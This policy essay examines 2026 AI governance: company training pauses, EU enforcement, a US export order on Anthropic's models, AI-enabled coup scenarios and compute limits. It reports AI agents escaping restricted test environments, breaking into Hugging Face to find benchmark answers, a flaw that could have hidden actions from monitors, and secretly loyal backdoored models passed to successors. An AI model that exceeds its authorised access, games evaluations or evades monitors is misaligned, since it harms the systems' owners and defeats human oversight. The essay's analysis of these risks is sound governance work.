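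The signatories agreed that it might make sense to turn these steps into law later. For now, the administration prefers working with companies to regulating them, as Vice President Vance made clear that day (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A new interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, has 120 days from early October to report on AI's risks and opportunities (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*), so its report is due in early February 2027.

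### The incidents and pauses of 2026

During the summer, several companies disclosed that AI agents had reached real computer systems during tests by developers or evaluators. In the best-known case, in July, OpenAI's agents were working on a hacking benchmark when they began to communicate through a shared software repository, then broke into Hugging Face to look for answers. Anthropic's models also got into other companies' systems. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet.

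In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had responded by pausing some training and moving resources to safety. The two companies had four more delays between them before the end of the year.

| Company and month | What it held back | For how long | Why, by its own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for models close to release | Two weeks, and until 28 August for its largest planned run | The attack on Hugging Face |
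| Anthropic, August | Outside hacking tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks | Incidents during its own tests |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model had reached the internet |
| OpenAI, September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| Anthropic, November | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks | To improve security and alignment |

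The September pause had the widest scope. OpenAI used the time to have teams of agents attack its own defences, and the agents found ways to escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. The company fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The public learned of this on 23 October.

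OpenAI had said it would resume frontier training once it was confident in its new safeguards, and it made that judgement itself. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI systems, reported on 22 October that an earlier review had found further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

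The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September, may have hurt OpenAI's business less than it seems. A business would hesitate to give its passwords and files to an agent that ignores the limits of its task. Shelving the model was good for safety, and it may also have protected OpenAI's reputation and spared it lawsuits. The other OpenAI pauses followed security failures that any company would want to fix.

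Anthropic's delay in November is harder to explain that way. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted it. The company moved the start of training from November to January and said it would wait longer if necessary. It also held back general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reported that dozens of technical staff moved to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow, and that the company found and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. But Amodei described these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

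Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons for caution. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed in September that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so a general slowdown would have suited it. Anthropic announced the training delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading. Pausing while in first place is also consistent with Anthropic's February policy, so the delay doesn't show what the company would do if it were behind.

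Some rivals kept releasing models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, Freedom Bunker reported, and Meta released Muse Spark Open in October. These releases don't show how competitors would respond to a public pause, because Amodei did not announce the delay until 30 November. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the idea of pacing in September but expected companies to withhold new capabilities from the public while continuing research at the same speed, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If he is right, delaying a release makes a company look slower without reducing the danger from models inside its laboratory.

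These pauses show that a company can slow down despite competition. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in September he had hoped that slowing down could give alignment research an extra year or two, and six weeks is about a ninth of a year. The companies also chose what to pause, when to pause it and when to resume. None is yet known to have accepted a delay of many months while a rival was overtaking it.

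### Can good practice spread by itself?

Amodei argues that one company's restraint might spread through what he calls a "race to the top". When people turn down other employers for Anthropic, he asks them to tell those companies which of Anthropic's safety practices influenced them. He writes that after a few such conversations, the other companies become much more interested in those practices. He reports similar pressure from customers and the media.

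The best evidence for this is the history of embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly an employee's access who check whether a company keeps its safety promises. Amodei committed Anthropic to them in his September essay, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. By the end of that month, six companies had agreed to external evaluation in the White House accord. Anthropic has since begun working with its evaluators.

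But the practice weakened as it spread. Companies that signed the accord only have to work with an external auditor or evaluator, who may get much less access than Amodei proposed. Even at the companies that made the stronger promise, thezvi argues, evaluators don't have full employee-like access, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

Another problem is who pays the evaluator. Amodei cites the precedent of bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside a bank but answer to a public authority. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. A contract that large gives the evaluator a reason not to upset its client.

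Admitting evaluators is also a fairly small concession, since a company can do it without falling behind its competitors. No competitor is known to have matched Anthropic's training delay. Amodei says the race to the top works best for the leading company, and thezvi objects that Anthropic therefore has to help push the frontier forward to improve how other companies at the frontier behave.

### What regulators did

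The Commission used its new powers within weeks of getting them. It sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. Some requests asked about safety, security and outside evaluation. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If a company's answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate its model.

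Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, later confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests for information about their agents' attacks. She thinks companies under competitive pressure may sell products they haven't tested enough, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. She also suspects that some of the industry's warnings about its own products are marketing.

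The incidents under inquiry began during testing, and some legal experts say the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out and affects the European market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* predicts that this broad reading will lead to court cases. Even if the Commission wins, this reading would let it step in only after a test had gone wrong.

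A request for information doesn't establish a breach, and by early December the Commission had announced no fine against a frontier developer over the incidents. Any fine could be years away. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft procedure that would give the Commission five years to act. Certain investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. This would help the Commission pursue complicated cases, but a company that skips a precaution to gain a few months' lead might profit long before it pays a fine.

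European legislators also postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the duties moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The amending law came into force on 27 July, six days before the first deadline. Competition with the United States and China was one motive, but the Commission also argued that companies did not yet have the technical standards they needed in order to comply. The dates for the rules on general-purpose models did not change.

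The same amendment banned AI systems that create intimate images of people without their consent, and the ban began to apply on 2 December. Companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Legislators can ban a product that few reputable companies want to sell without much fear that their industry will fall behind. Competition makes it harder for them to keep rules that would slow the whole industry.

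### Slowing down together

The companies made all five of their delays separately, and American antitrust law gives them a reason to. It forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, because that is how a cartel raises prices. One company can delay its own model, and several can usually develop common safety standards. But if they agreed that none of them would train a better model before June, a court might treat them as a cartel even if their motive was safety.

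Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* explains that he wants an antitrust waiver so that companies in democratic countries can agree on limits. A waiver would permit such an agreement but wouldn't require companies to keep it.

A law that applies to every frontier developer avoids both difficulties, because companies that obey it aren't making an agreement with one another and none can opt out. "Pacing the Frontier", a letter signed by employees in July, had asked the government for help for much the same reason, and it did not commit their employers to anything. By November Amodei was proposing five elements for such a law. Companies would assess risks whenever they started to train a frontier model or use it internally, which would close the gap that troubles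 the Commission. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block their training, internal use or release. Every company would also have to host embedded evaluators.

The two remaining elements concern the speed of development. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor, except for safety work. Anthropic has adopted a version of this rule for itself, with a 14-day wait. Regulators would also stop companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability until safety had improved to match. Diario TI reports that Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute, but he suggests no levels and would leave an expert agency to set them.

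The American Conservative argues that the whole plan is a gift to established companies, which can afford evaluators and lawyers when newcomers can't. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, which answers part of the objection. A startup could grow without these costs until it approached the frontier, but would then face them just as it began to threaten the leaders. The objection is stronger against rules that add paperwork than against a waiting period, which most hurts the companies with the best models.

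People who fear AI more than cartels think the plan is too weak. Thezvi doubts that anyone can write requirements for a risk report that a determined company couldn't game, and he wants to know what would happen after a model failed a test.

A speed limit is also difficult to check. The New Indian Express contrasts it with the arms-control treaties that Amodei offers as a model, which capped missiles that satellites could count. From outside, a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same as one where a model is answering users' questions. An inspector would need to see which model was doing the research and how much of it people still directed, which is among the information that frontier companies guard most closely.

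## Whether central control concentrates power

If regulators can stop a company from training or releasing a model, as Amodei proposes, they help decide who gets advanced AI. The main objection to top-down governance is that people with this power may keep the best AI for themselves. A company that withholds its own models raises the same worry.

### How a few people could take power with AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, starts from the premise, shared by Kulveit and colleagues, that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. It describes three ways AI could weaken this check.

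As competition pushes armies and ministries to hand more of their work to AI, it could replace the people whose cooperation a ruler needs. If the systems obey whoever heads the organisation, fewer people will be left to refuse an illegal order or warn the public. A head of government could then seize power by ordering the systems to arrest the opposition, and might eventually not need even the people who supported the coup.

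The fewer people a plot requires, the more likely it is that none of them will refuse to take part or expose it. If it takes 1,000 people, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of refusing or exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000. If AI cuts the number to 20, the chance rises to 82 per cent.

AI systems could also serve someone in secret. For example, the head of an AI company who had replaced most of the research staff with obedient AI systems could tell them to train a model that appears to respect the law but secretly favours its maker. No employee would see the instruction. That model could help train its successor and pass the loyalty on. The armed forces might eventually buy a later version, find nothing wrong in their tests and let it control their drones. Davidson and colleagues point to experiments in which researchers trained models to hide a goal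 until a trigger appeared, but those experiments don't show that a loyalty would survive a long line of successors.

A small group could gain exclusive access to the best AI. Recursive self-improvement may put the leading developer far ahead of its rivals. Its executives, or the officials who oversee it, could then keep the newest model to themselves, citing security. They could run millions of copies to plan strategy, break into military computers and design weapons. They might not need to defeat a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

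Top-down governance most directly affects exclusive access, because a licence or an export ban lets officials decide who may use a model. But a company's chief executive could follow any of these routes in a country with no AI laws, and inspectors might prevent that. The risk from central control therefore depends largely on whether the rules also bind the state. If a law forbids everyone, including the army and the intelligence services, to train a certain kind of model, nobody gets exclusive access to one as long as everyone obeys, but exempting the state creates the monopoly that people fear. Worldwide surveillance of chips carries a similar risk, because the people who run it learn what everyone else is building.

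### One national project or several

The extreme form of central control is a single national project, in which a government merges its country's AI developers or shuts down all but one. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares this with several competing Western projects, which in practice would mostly be American.

A merger would end the race between American companies, although teams inside the project might still compete. Forethought doubts this benefit is large, because regulation could also restrain separate companies. Rivalry also does some good, since companies look for faults in one another's models and publish safety research to appear more responsible.

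Merging American AI developers into one project could lengthen or shorten the country's lead over China. By pooling the developers' chips, the United States might extend its lead and have more time to pause at the most dangerous stage. But bureaucracy could slow the project down, and China might respond by merging its own developers or trying to hold the Americans back, for instance by blockading Taiwan. If the merger let the United States succeed six months sooner, but China's reaction let China succeed eight months sooner, the American lead would shrink by two months. A government that had created the project to beat China would also find it politically harder to pause.

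The effect on information security is similarly uncertain. If three companies each have an independent 20 per cent chance of having their model weights stolen in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 49 per cent. A single project would be safer if its own risk were lower than that. But spies would have a stronger motive to attack it, and a very large project would have more staff and buildings to protect. The government could also provide or require strong security at several companies without merging them. Forethought expects a merger to improve protection against less capable thieves more than against China, which has the resources for a serious attack and would be even more eager to make one.

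The clearest effect of putting AI development under a single project is that it would concentrate power. The project would have no competitors with the expertise and motive to expose its wrongdoing. Without rivals, it also wouldn't need to sell its best models, so everyone else would probably have worse AI. A president could supervise one project more closely than several, which would bring it closer to the government. To limit its power, lawmakers could let many companies adapt and sell its models, or forbid it to lobby politicians and invest in the media. But the government could reverse these policies, whereas competing companies have to sell good products to survive.

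Forethought's best guess is that merging AI projects into one would probably do more harm than good, because of the danger from concentrated power. But it considers the question very unclear and says it could be wrong if only a single project can keep its weights safe, if regulation fails to restrain several companies, if China lacks the compute to speed up much, or if someone designs convincing checks on a single project.

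The answer also depends on how likely an AI takeover is. The researchers put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, a lower estimate than many others give. Suppose a merger would cut the risk of a takeover by a fifth but add 3 percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the takeover risk starts at 10 per cent, merging does net harm because it removes 2 points of risk and adds 3, but if it starts at 40 per cent, merging helps because it removes 8. These numbers are illustrative, and Forethought doubts that merging would reduce the takeover risk much.

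Forethought also disputes the claim that a single project is inevitable. Rising costs will probably reduce the number of developers, but if advanced AI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both make a profit. Forethought thinks the design of the projects matters more than their number. For example, a central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then let private companies adapt models nearly as capable as its best. Or several developers could remain independent but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

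### Who could use Mythos and Fable

Anthropic and the US government both restricted advanced models in 2026. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to the members of Project Glasswing and did not plan to make it generally available, according to Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*. In June it released two versions of its next model. Fable 5, for the public, passed risky questions to an older model, and Mythos 5 went to selected cyber defenders, infrastructure providers and biology researchers, according to Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals*.

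On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, from both models. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order covered its own foreign employees and that it had to disable the models for all customers to be sure of complying. Americans lost access too because the company couldn't reliably sort users by nationality.

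| Date in 2026 | Who decided | Who could use the models |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Selected organisations could use Mythos Preview |
| 9 June | Anthropic | The public could use Fable 5, and selected defenders and researchers could use Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce Department | No customers could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 |
| Late June | Commerce Department | A small group of American cybersecurity firms could use Mythos 5 again |
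| 30 June | Commerce Department | Foreign nationals no longer needed a licence, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day |

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the different reasons the two sides gave for the order. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had found a way past Fable's safeguards. He said that the method enabled a cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method had found only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities.

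Some people suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new order. This doesn't prove that Commerce meant to punish the company, but the letter gave no details of the danger, so outsiders couldn't easily check the department's reasons.

The Commerce Department withdrew the order after 18 days. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to find and address security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. The department kept the right to restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The government gained influence over models that Anthropic hadn't yet released. OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request,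 though OpenAI's chief executive said the process wasn't ideal.

### Uncertain legal ground

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence for an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. One is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered people from every foreign country. The other is a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

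It isn't clear that using a model counts as an export. If a company gives controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the rules can treat that as an export. But a Fable user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights. In 2016, the Commerce Department explained that potential access to a technology alone was not enough to count as an export, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

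The government could argue that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing, because people can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

Rozenshtein, a law professor writing before the letter became public, thought the legal basis was plausible. In his view, export law applied most clearly to a model's weights, though some of the model's answers might also count as controlled technology if they helped people build cyberweapons. But he noted that export controls had not traditionally covered remote access, which was why the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to expand them to include it. A legal technology company sued on 23 June, a week before Commerce withdrew the order.

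Officials said they wanted to prevent cyberattacks, and they restored access in under three weeks, so the episode is weak evidence that a government would hoard AI. It is stronger evidence that officials can cut off almost everyone's access to a model within hours, based on disputed facts and an uncertain reading of the law.

### What the critics fear

The Stimson Center warned that officials who can restrict a model for safety can also use that power to discipline a company they dislike. Foreign customers also now know that Washington can cut them off, and the think tank expects some countries to turn to Chinese AI instead. Some European lawmakers concluded that the European Union needed its own AI. CEPA, a policy institute, argued that the order had hurt cyber defenders while Chinese competitors gained ground. The American government could therefore lose some of its control by using that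 control too freely.

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, mainly criticizes the AI companies. He warns of a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can do the most advanced work only if a few laboratories let them. His example is a safeguard in Anthropic's product that could quietly give worse answers to people who seemed to be training a competing model. Anthropic made the safeguard visible after researchers complained. Konwinski objects less to the decision itself than to the company's assumption that it was entitled to make it.

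He wants governments, donors and companies to fund a research commons with frontier-scale compute. He admits that its budget wouldn't match those of the largest laboratories, so it couldn't balance their power by itself. But it could train and employ independent experts who understand the systems well enough to challenge the companies' claims.

In *All Watched Over*, Boaz Barak observes that there were many real Soviet spies in the McCarthy period and that the National Security Agency dealt with real terrorists, but he thinks in hindsight that the loss of liberty wasn't worth it. He also doubts that people can reach a decentralised future by centralised means. The McCarthy and NSA precedents are a good reason to distrust emergency powers, but they involved threats that the United States survived. If a single failure could kill millions of people, waiting to see whether officials had exaggerated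 the danger would be much riskier.

### Safeguards against the regulator

Supporters of top-down governance can reply that a law can restrain officials as well as companies. It could let one agency set the standards, require independent testers to examine models, and allow courts to overturn decisions. Officials would then find it harder to misuse their power because they would need the cooperation of several bodies.

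A government that believed it was in a race would be tempted to skip these steps. It could claim that any delay would benefit a rival, and judges often defer to the executive on national security. It might help if emergency restrictions expired after, say, 14 days unless a court renewed them, because officials would then have to justify keeping them in force. But a government might get around the deadline by calling each new model a separate emergency.

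Published rules would let everyone see when officials treated one company differently from another. Two days before the order, Amodei called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties in four areas of risk, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He also wanted any government power to block releases to include protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein likewise thinks Congress must set standards and a clear process if Washington is going to switch models on and off.

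But officials can follow different rules when the published ones are inconvenient. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out that ten days before the order, the White House had chosen voluntary review of new models and disclaimed mandatory licensing. To prevent this, a law would have to create a new process and also limit the use of export controls and other powers against models. Legislators would probably include an exception for emergencies, which a government in a race would want to use.

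Licensing several developers would preserve more competition than a national project, and one developer could expose another's hidden loyalties. Forethought suggests that the leading developer could be required to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model, to keep it from getting too far ahead. A cap on each developer's share of compute might also help keep several in the market.

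Developers who compete with one another may still depend on the same government for their licences. OpenAI's restriction of GPT-5.6 suggests that officials can influence a second company without a formal order. A government worried about China might also merge its developers to pool their chips, or stop requiring the leader to help its rivals. Companies and their investors would have strong reasons to resist a merger, so the safeguard of having several developers could outlast a promise that only officials have an interest in keeping. However, race models generally find that more developers make a race more dangerous.

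Outside auditors could test the most powerful models for hidden loyalties and check who uses them and for what. If four independent auditors each have a 50 per cent chance of finding a hidden loyalty, the chance that at least one finds it is 94 per cent. Most of that advantage disappears if they all rely on the same testing tools or see only what the developer chooses to show them. In a race, a government could classify the project, exclude inconvenient auditors as security risks, and refuse to wait for the others. Audits would be more likely to survive if the government couldn't dismiss the auditors and needed their approval before a model was deployed.

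Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to obey the law and refuse to help anyone seize power, including the developer's own executives. They also want governments to buy from several suppliers. Armed forces in a race may see a system that can refuse orders as a weakness. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic during a dispute over the military use of its Claude models, and a government can usually look for a more compliant supplier. It would find this safeguard harder to remove if every developer able to build the best systems insisted on it.

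## Limits on total computing power and on its use

Officials have less room for favouritism when they enforce a limit on compute than when they decide who may use a particular model, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5. AI Futures Project points out that a compute limit applies equally to every frontier company, so a government can't use it to punish a company it dislikes. But someone has to choose what to limit and by how much, and proposals differ widely on both.

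The strictest proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that would ban large training runs, possibly for decades. In Chapter 8 of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes building limits into the chips themselves. Vitalik Buterin's plan for defensive technology includes an emergency pause button. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out "Plan A", in which the United States and China share a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together. Four months later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed limiting only the compute that companies use to make AI more capable.

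| Design | What it limits | Level | Whom it binds | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Operations in a training run, and chips outside monitored sites | Ban above 10²⁴ operations, approval above 10²², and at most 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored | As many states as possible, led by the United States and China | Possibly decades, until alignment methods have succeeded for years and experts agree that they work |
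| Aguirre | Computation for training and running AI | Allowances and speeds that an authority sets | Owners of specialised AI chips | Until each allowance runs out, unless the authority renews it |
| Buterin | Compute available worldwide | A cut of 90 to 99 per cent | Owners of industrial AI chips | One to two years |
| AI Futures Project, Plan A | Capability of AI models | A shared ceiling that rises over time | The United States and China, then other countries | Until about 2040, if people have solved alignment by then |
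| Larsen and Dean | Share of a company's compute that goes into improving capabilities | 15 per cent | AI companies | From January 2027 until a more durable arrangement replaces it |

### A ban on large training runs

Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would approve and monitor training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and larger runs would be banned. The ban would begin well below the frontier, ruling out new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, or gpt-oss-120b, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models.

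To convert a threshold into chips and days, assume again that each H100 achieves 40 per cent of 10¹⁵ operations per second:

*days = threshold ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400)*

A cluster of 20,000 H100s would pass the banned level of 10²⁴ operations in a day and a half, and 1,000 H100s would take 29 days. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need almost five years. That is slow enough to make 16 a plausible limit for chips outside monitored sites, though a group with that many could still reach 10²² operations in 18 days.

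This holds only if algorithms do not improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. The next table shows what would happen if that continued.

| Years after the limit begins | What a run of 10²⁴ operations could match at the original efficiency | Operations needed to match the original 10²⁴ run | Time 16 H100s would take to do so |
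|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 5 years |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 20 months |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 201 days |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | 67 days |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²² | 22 days |

After four years, a legal run could match one that originally took 8.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which is more than Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5. Sixteen unmonitored chips could match a run at the original limit in about three weeks. A couple of months later, matching it would take fewer than 10²² operations and wouldn't need approval. To keep the limit equally strict, governments would have to cut it by two thirds every year, and ordinary computers would eventually be powerful enough to exceed it.

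The threefold rate is uncertain. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts it at about 3.5, and at that rate the same legal run would be equivalent to 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations after four years. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary operations by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress at once. But researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so a compute limit should also slow the algorithmic progress that weakens it. In the *Forecasting* paper's model, if compute grows half as fast, so does the length of task that AI can complete.

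Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that advances general AI. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it, few enough for governments to keep track of them through interviews and whistleblowers. Inspectors would check that approved training runs used only methods on an agreed list. Developers could still build AI for particular uses, such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting science, but they argue that the rest of the treaty would stop working without these restrictions.

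A government that left the treaty would already have chips, and with 200,000 H100s it could repeat a training run of Grok 4's estimated size in about 72 days. It would have to do more than that to beat the models everybody could still use, but its rivals would not be advancing, so it could keep any lead it gained. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger. If the treaty required countries to decommission existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to break out of it, but people would also lose the safe uses of AI. The draft lets countries keep the chips and relies on inspections, sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt a rogue project.

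The draft also depends on starting early. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, a ban on training can't stop people from causing harm by running it, and governments would need more invasive controls on everyday use. If Amodei was right in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement had begun, that point may already have passed. People would also keep any open-weight models they had downloaded.

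### Limits inside the chip

Aguirre compares AI chips to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and hard to make. But chips are easier to regulate in one way, because manufacturers can build controls into them. Many phones already block unapproved operating systems and become useless to a thief. Similar features could make an AI chip check its location or connect only to chips on an approved list, which would cap the size of a cluster.

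An authority could also issue a licence for a fixed amount of computation, after which the chips would stop until they received another. If each licence covered 10²² operations, a cluster of 20,000 H100s would need a new one about every 21 minutes. The authority could switch off a model by withholding the next licence. It could also limit how fast a model runs, which would help with dangerous models that developers have already trained.

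To escape these limits, a company would have to break the hardware or use older chips without the controls, because changing its software wouldn't be enough. Doing so would let it train bigger models or run them faster than its competitors. A state with its own chip industry could escape more easily, because it could tell its factories to omit the controls. Aguirre thinks the most dangerous development needs an international ban, since a company could otherwise move to a country without one.

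Chips that depend on renewed licences could also provide Buterin's pause button. In an emergency, governments would stop renewing licences for most chips, to give people a year or two to prepare. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, AI Futures Project estimates that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, goes about five times as fast with ten times the compute. If the same relationship holds when compute shrinks, a 90 per cent cut for two years would allow about five months of normal progress, and a 99 per cent cut for one year would allow about two weeks.

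Such a cut would be extremely disruptive. If running models takes 80 per cent of all AI compute, the lower of the two estimates Sastry and colleagues cite, a 90 per cent cut would leave users with only an eighth of their normal service even if all training stopped. If one state kept all its chips running while everyone else fell to 10 per cent, its compute relative to theirs would rise tenfold, or a hundredfold if they fell to 1 per cent. Countries would therefore have a reason to stockpile chips without the controls before any cut was ordered.

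### Limiting research and sparing customers

Larsen and Dean's proposal is much less disruptive for the public. In their example, a frontier company spends about 66 per cent of its compute on making AI more capable and 19 per cent on serving customers. They would move most of that 66 per cent to serving customers, safety research and systems that detect misuse. The company would keep its chips and could earn more from them in the short run.

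Companies would first have to measure their compute use by logging every job on their chips, including who started it, which type of chip it used and for how long, and what code or data went into it. When a job runs a finished model, the log would also show whether any of the output was used in training. The entry for a research job would identify any AI agents it started, because agents can launch further jobs.

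AI systems and human reviewers would then classify the jobs. Work would count towards the limit if it made AI any more capable, even if it also made AI safer. This includes testing algorithms, producing training data, training better models, and using AI assistants for any of these. Larsen and Dean admit that this work is hard to separate from the rest. The company would add up its computing use in a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and report idle chips separately.

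The company would publish the results, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Larsen and Dean also want the company to estimate the error in each disclosure and to describe, for example, 30 randomly chosen projects that it didn't count as capabilities work. They don't think the basic version could withstand determined cheating, but they argue that further measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all the company's compute, a company that reported 15 per cent might be using 21 per cent, which is 40 per cent over the limit.

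AI Futures Project's earlier proposal would reduce the need to classify how compute is used by making companies publish their safety research. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share the results with its competitors, so it would have little reason to cheat. But it might keep its best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less useful. The group therefore proposed starting with a minimum of 5 per cent of compute for published safety work and raising it to 25 per cent if the system worked.

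### Where the one-year estimate comes from

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent limit from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. The length of the delay would depend on how far away the explosion is, how much research slows when it has less compute, and how well companies comply.

The figures that Forethought cites give a sense of how sensitive the estimate is. Cutting capabilities compute from 66 to 15 per cent is a 4.4-fold reduction. If a tenfold reduction makes progress five times slower, a 4.4-fold one makes it about 2.8 times slower. The delay is then

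*delay = (2.8 − 1) × time the remaining work would take at full speed*

The limit would delay the explosion by a year if companies were about six and a half months from it at full speed, and by almost three years if they were 18 months away. A company that already spent less than 66 per cent on capabilities would slow down less.

Safety research could also help companies make AI more capable. When AI Futures Project modelled its own limits in August, it assumed that safety research would advance capabilities as much as an extra 5 per cent of compute would. If the same were true here, companies would in effect have 20 per cent of compute for capabilities research, and a one-year delay would shrink to less than nine months.

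Growth in total compute matters too, because the limit is a percentage. If a company's compute tripled every year, it would take about 16 months for 15 per cent of its chips to provide as much research compute as 66 per cent had at the start. The company would still be slower than without the limit, but the limit would not stop it from eventually doing more research than before.

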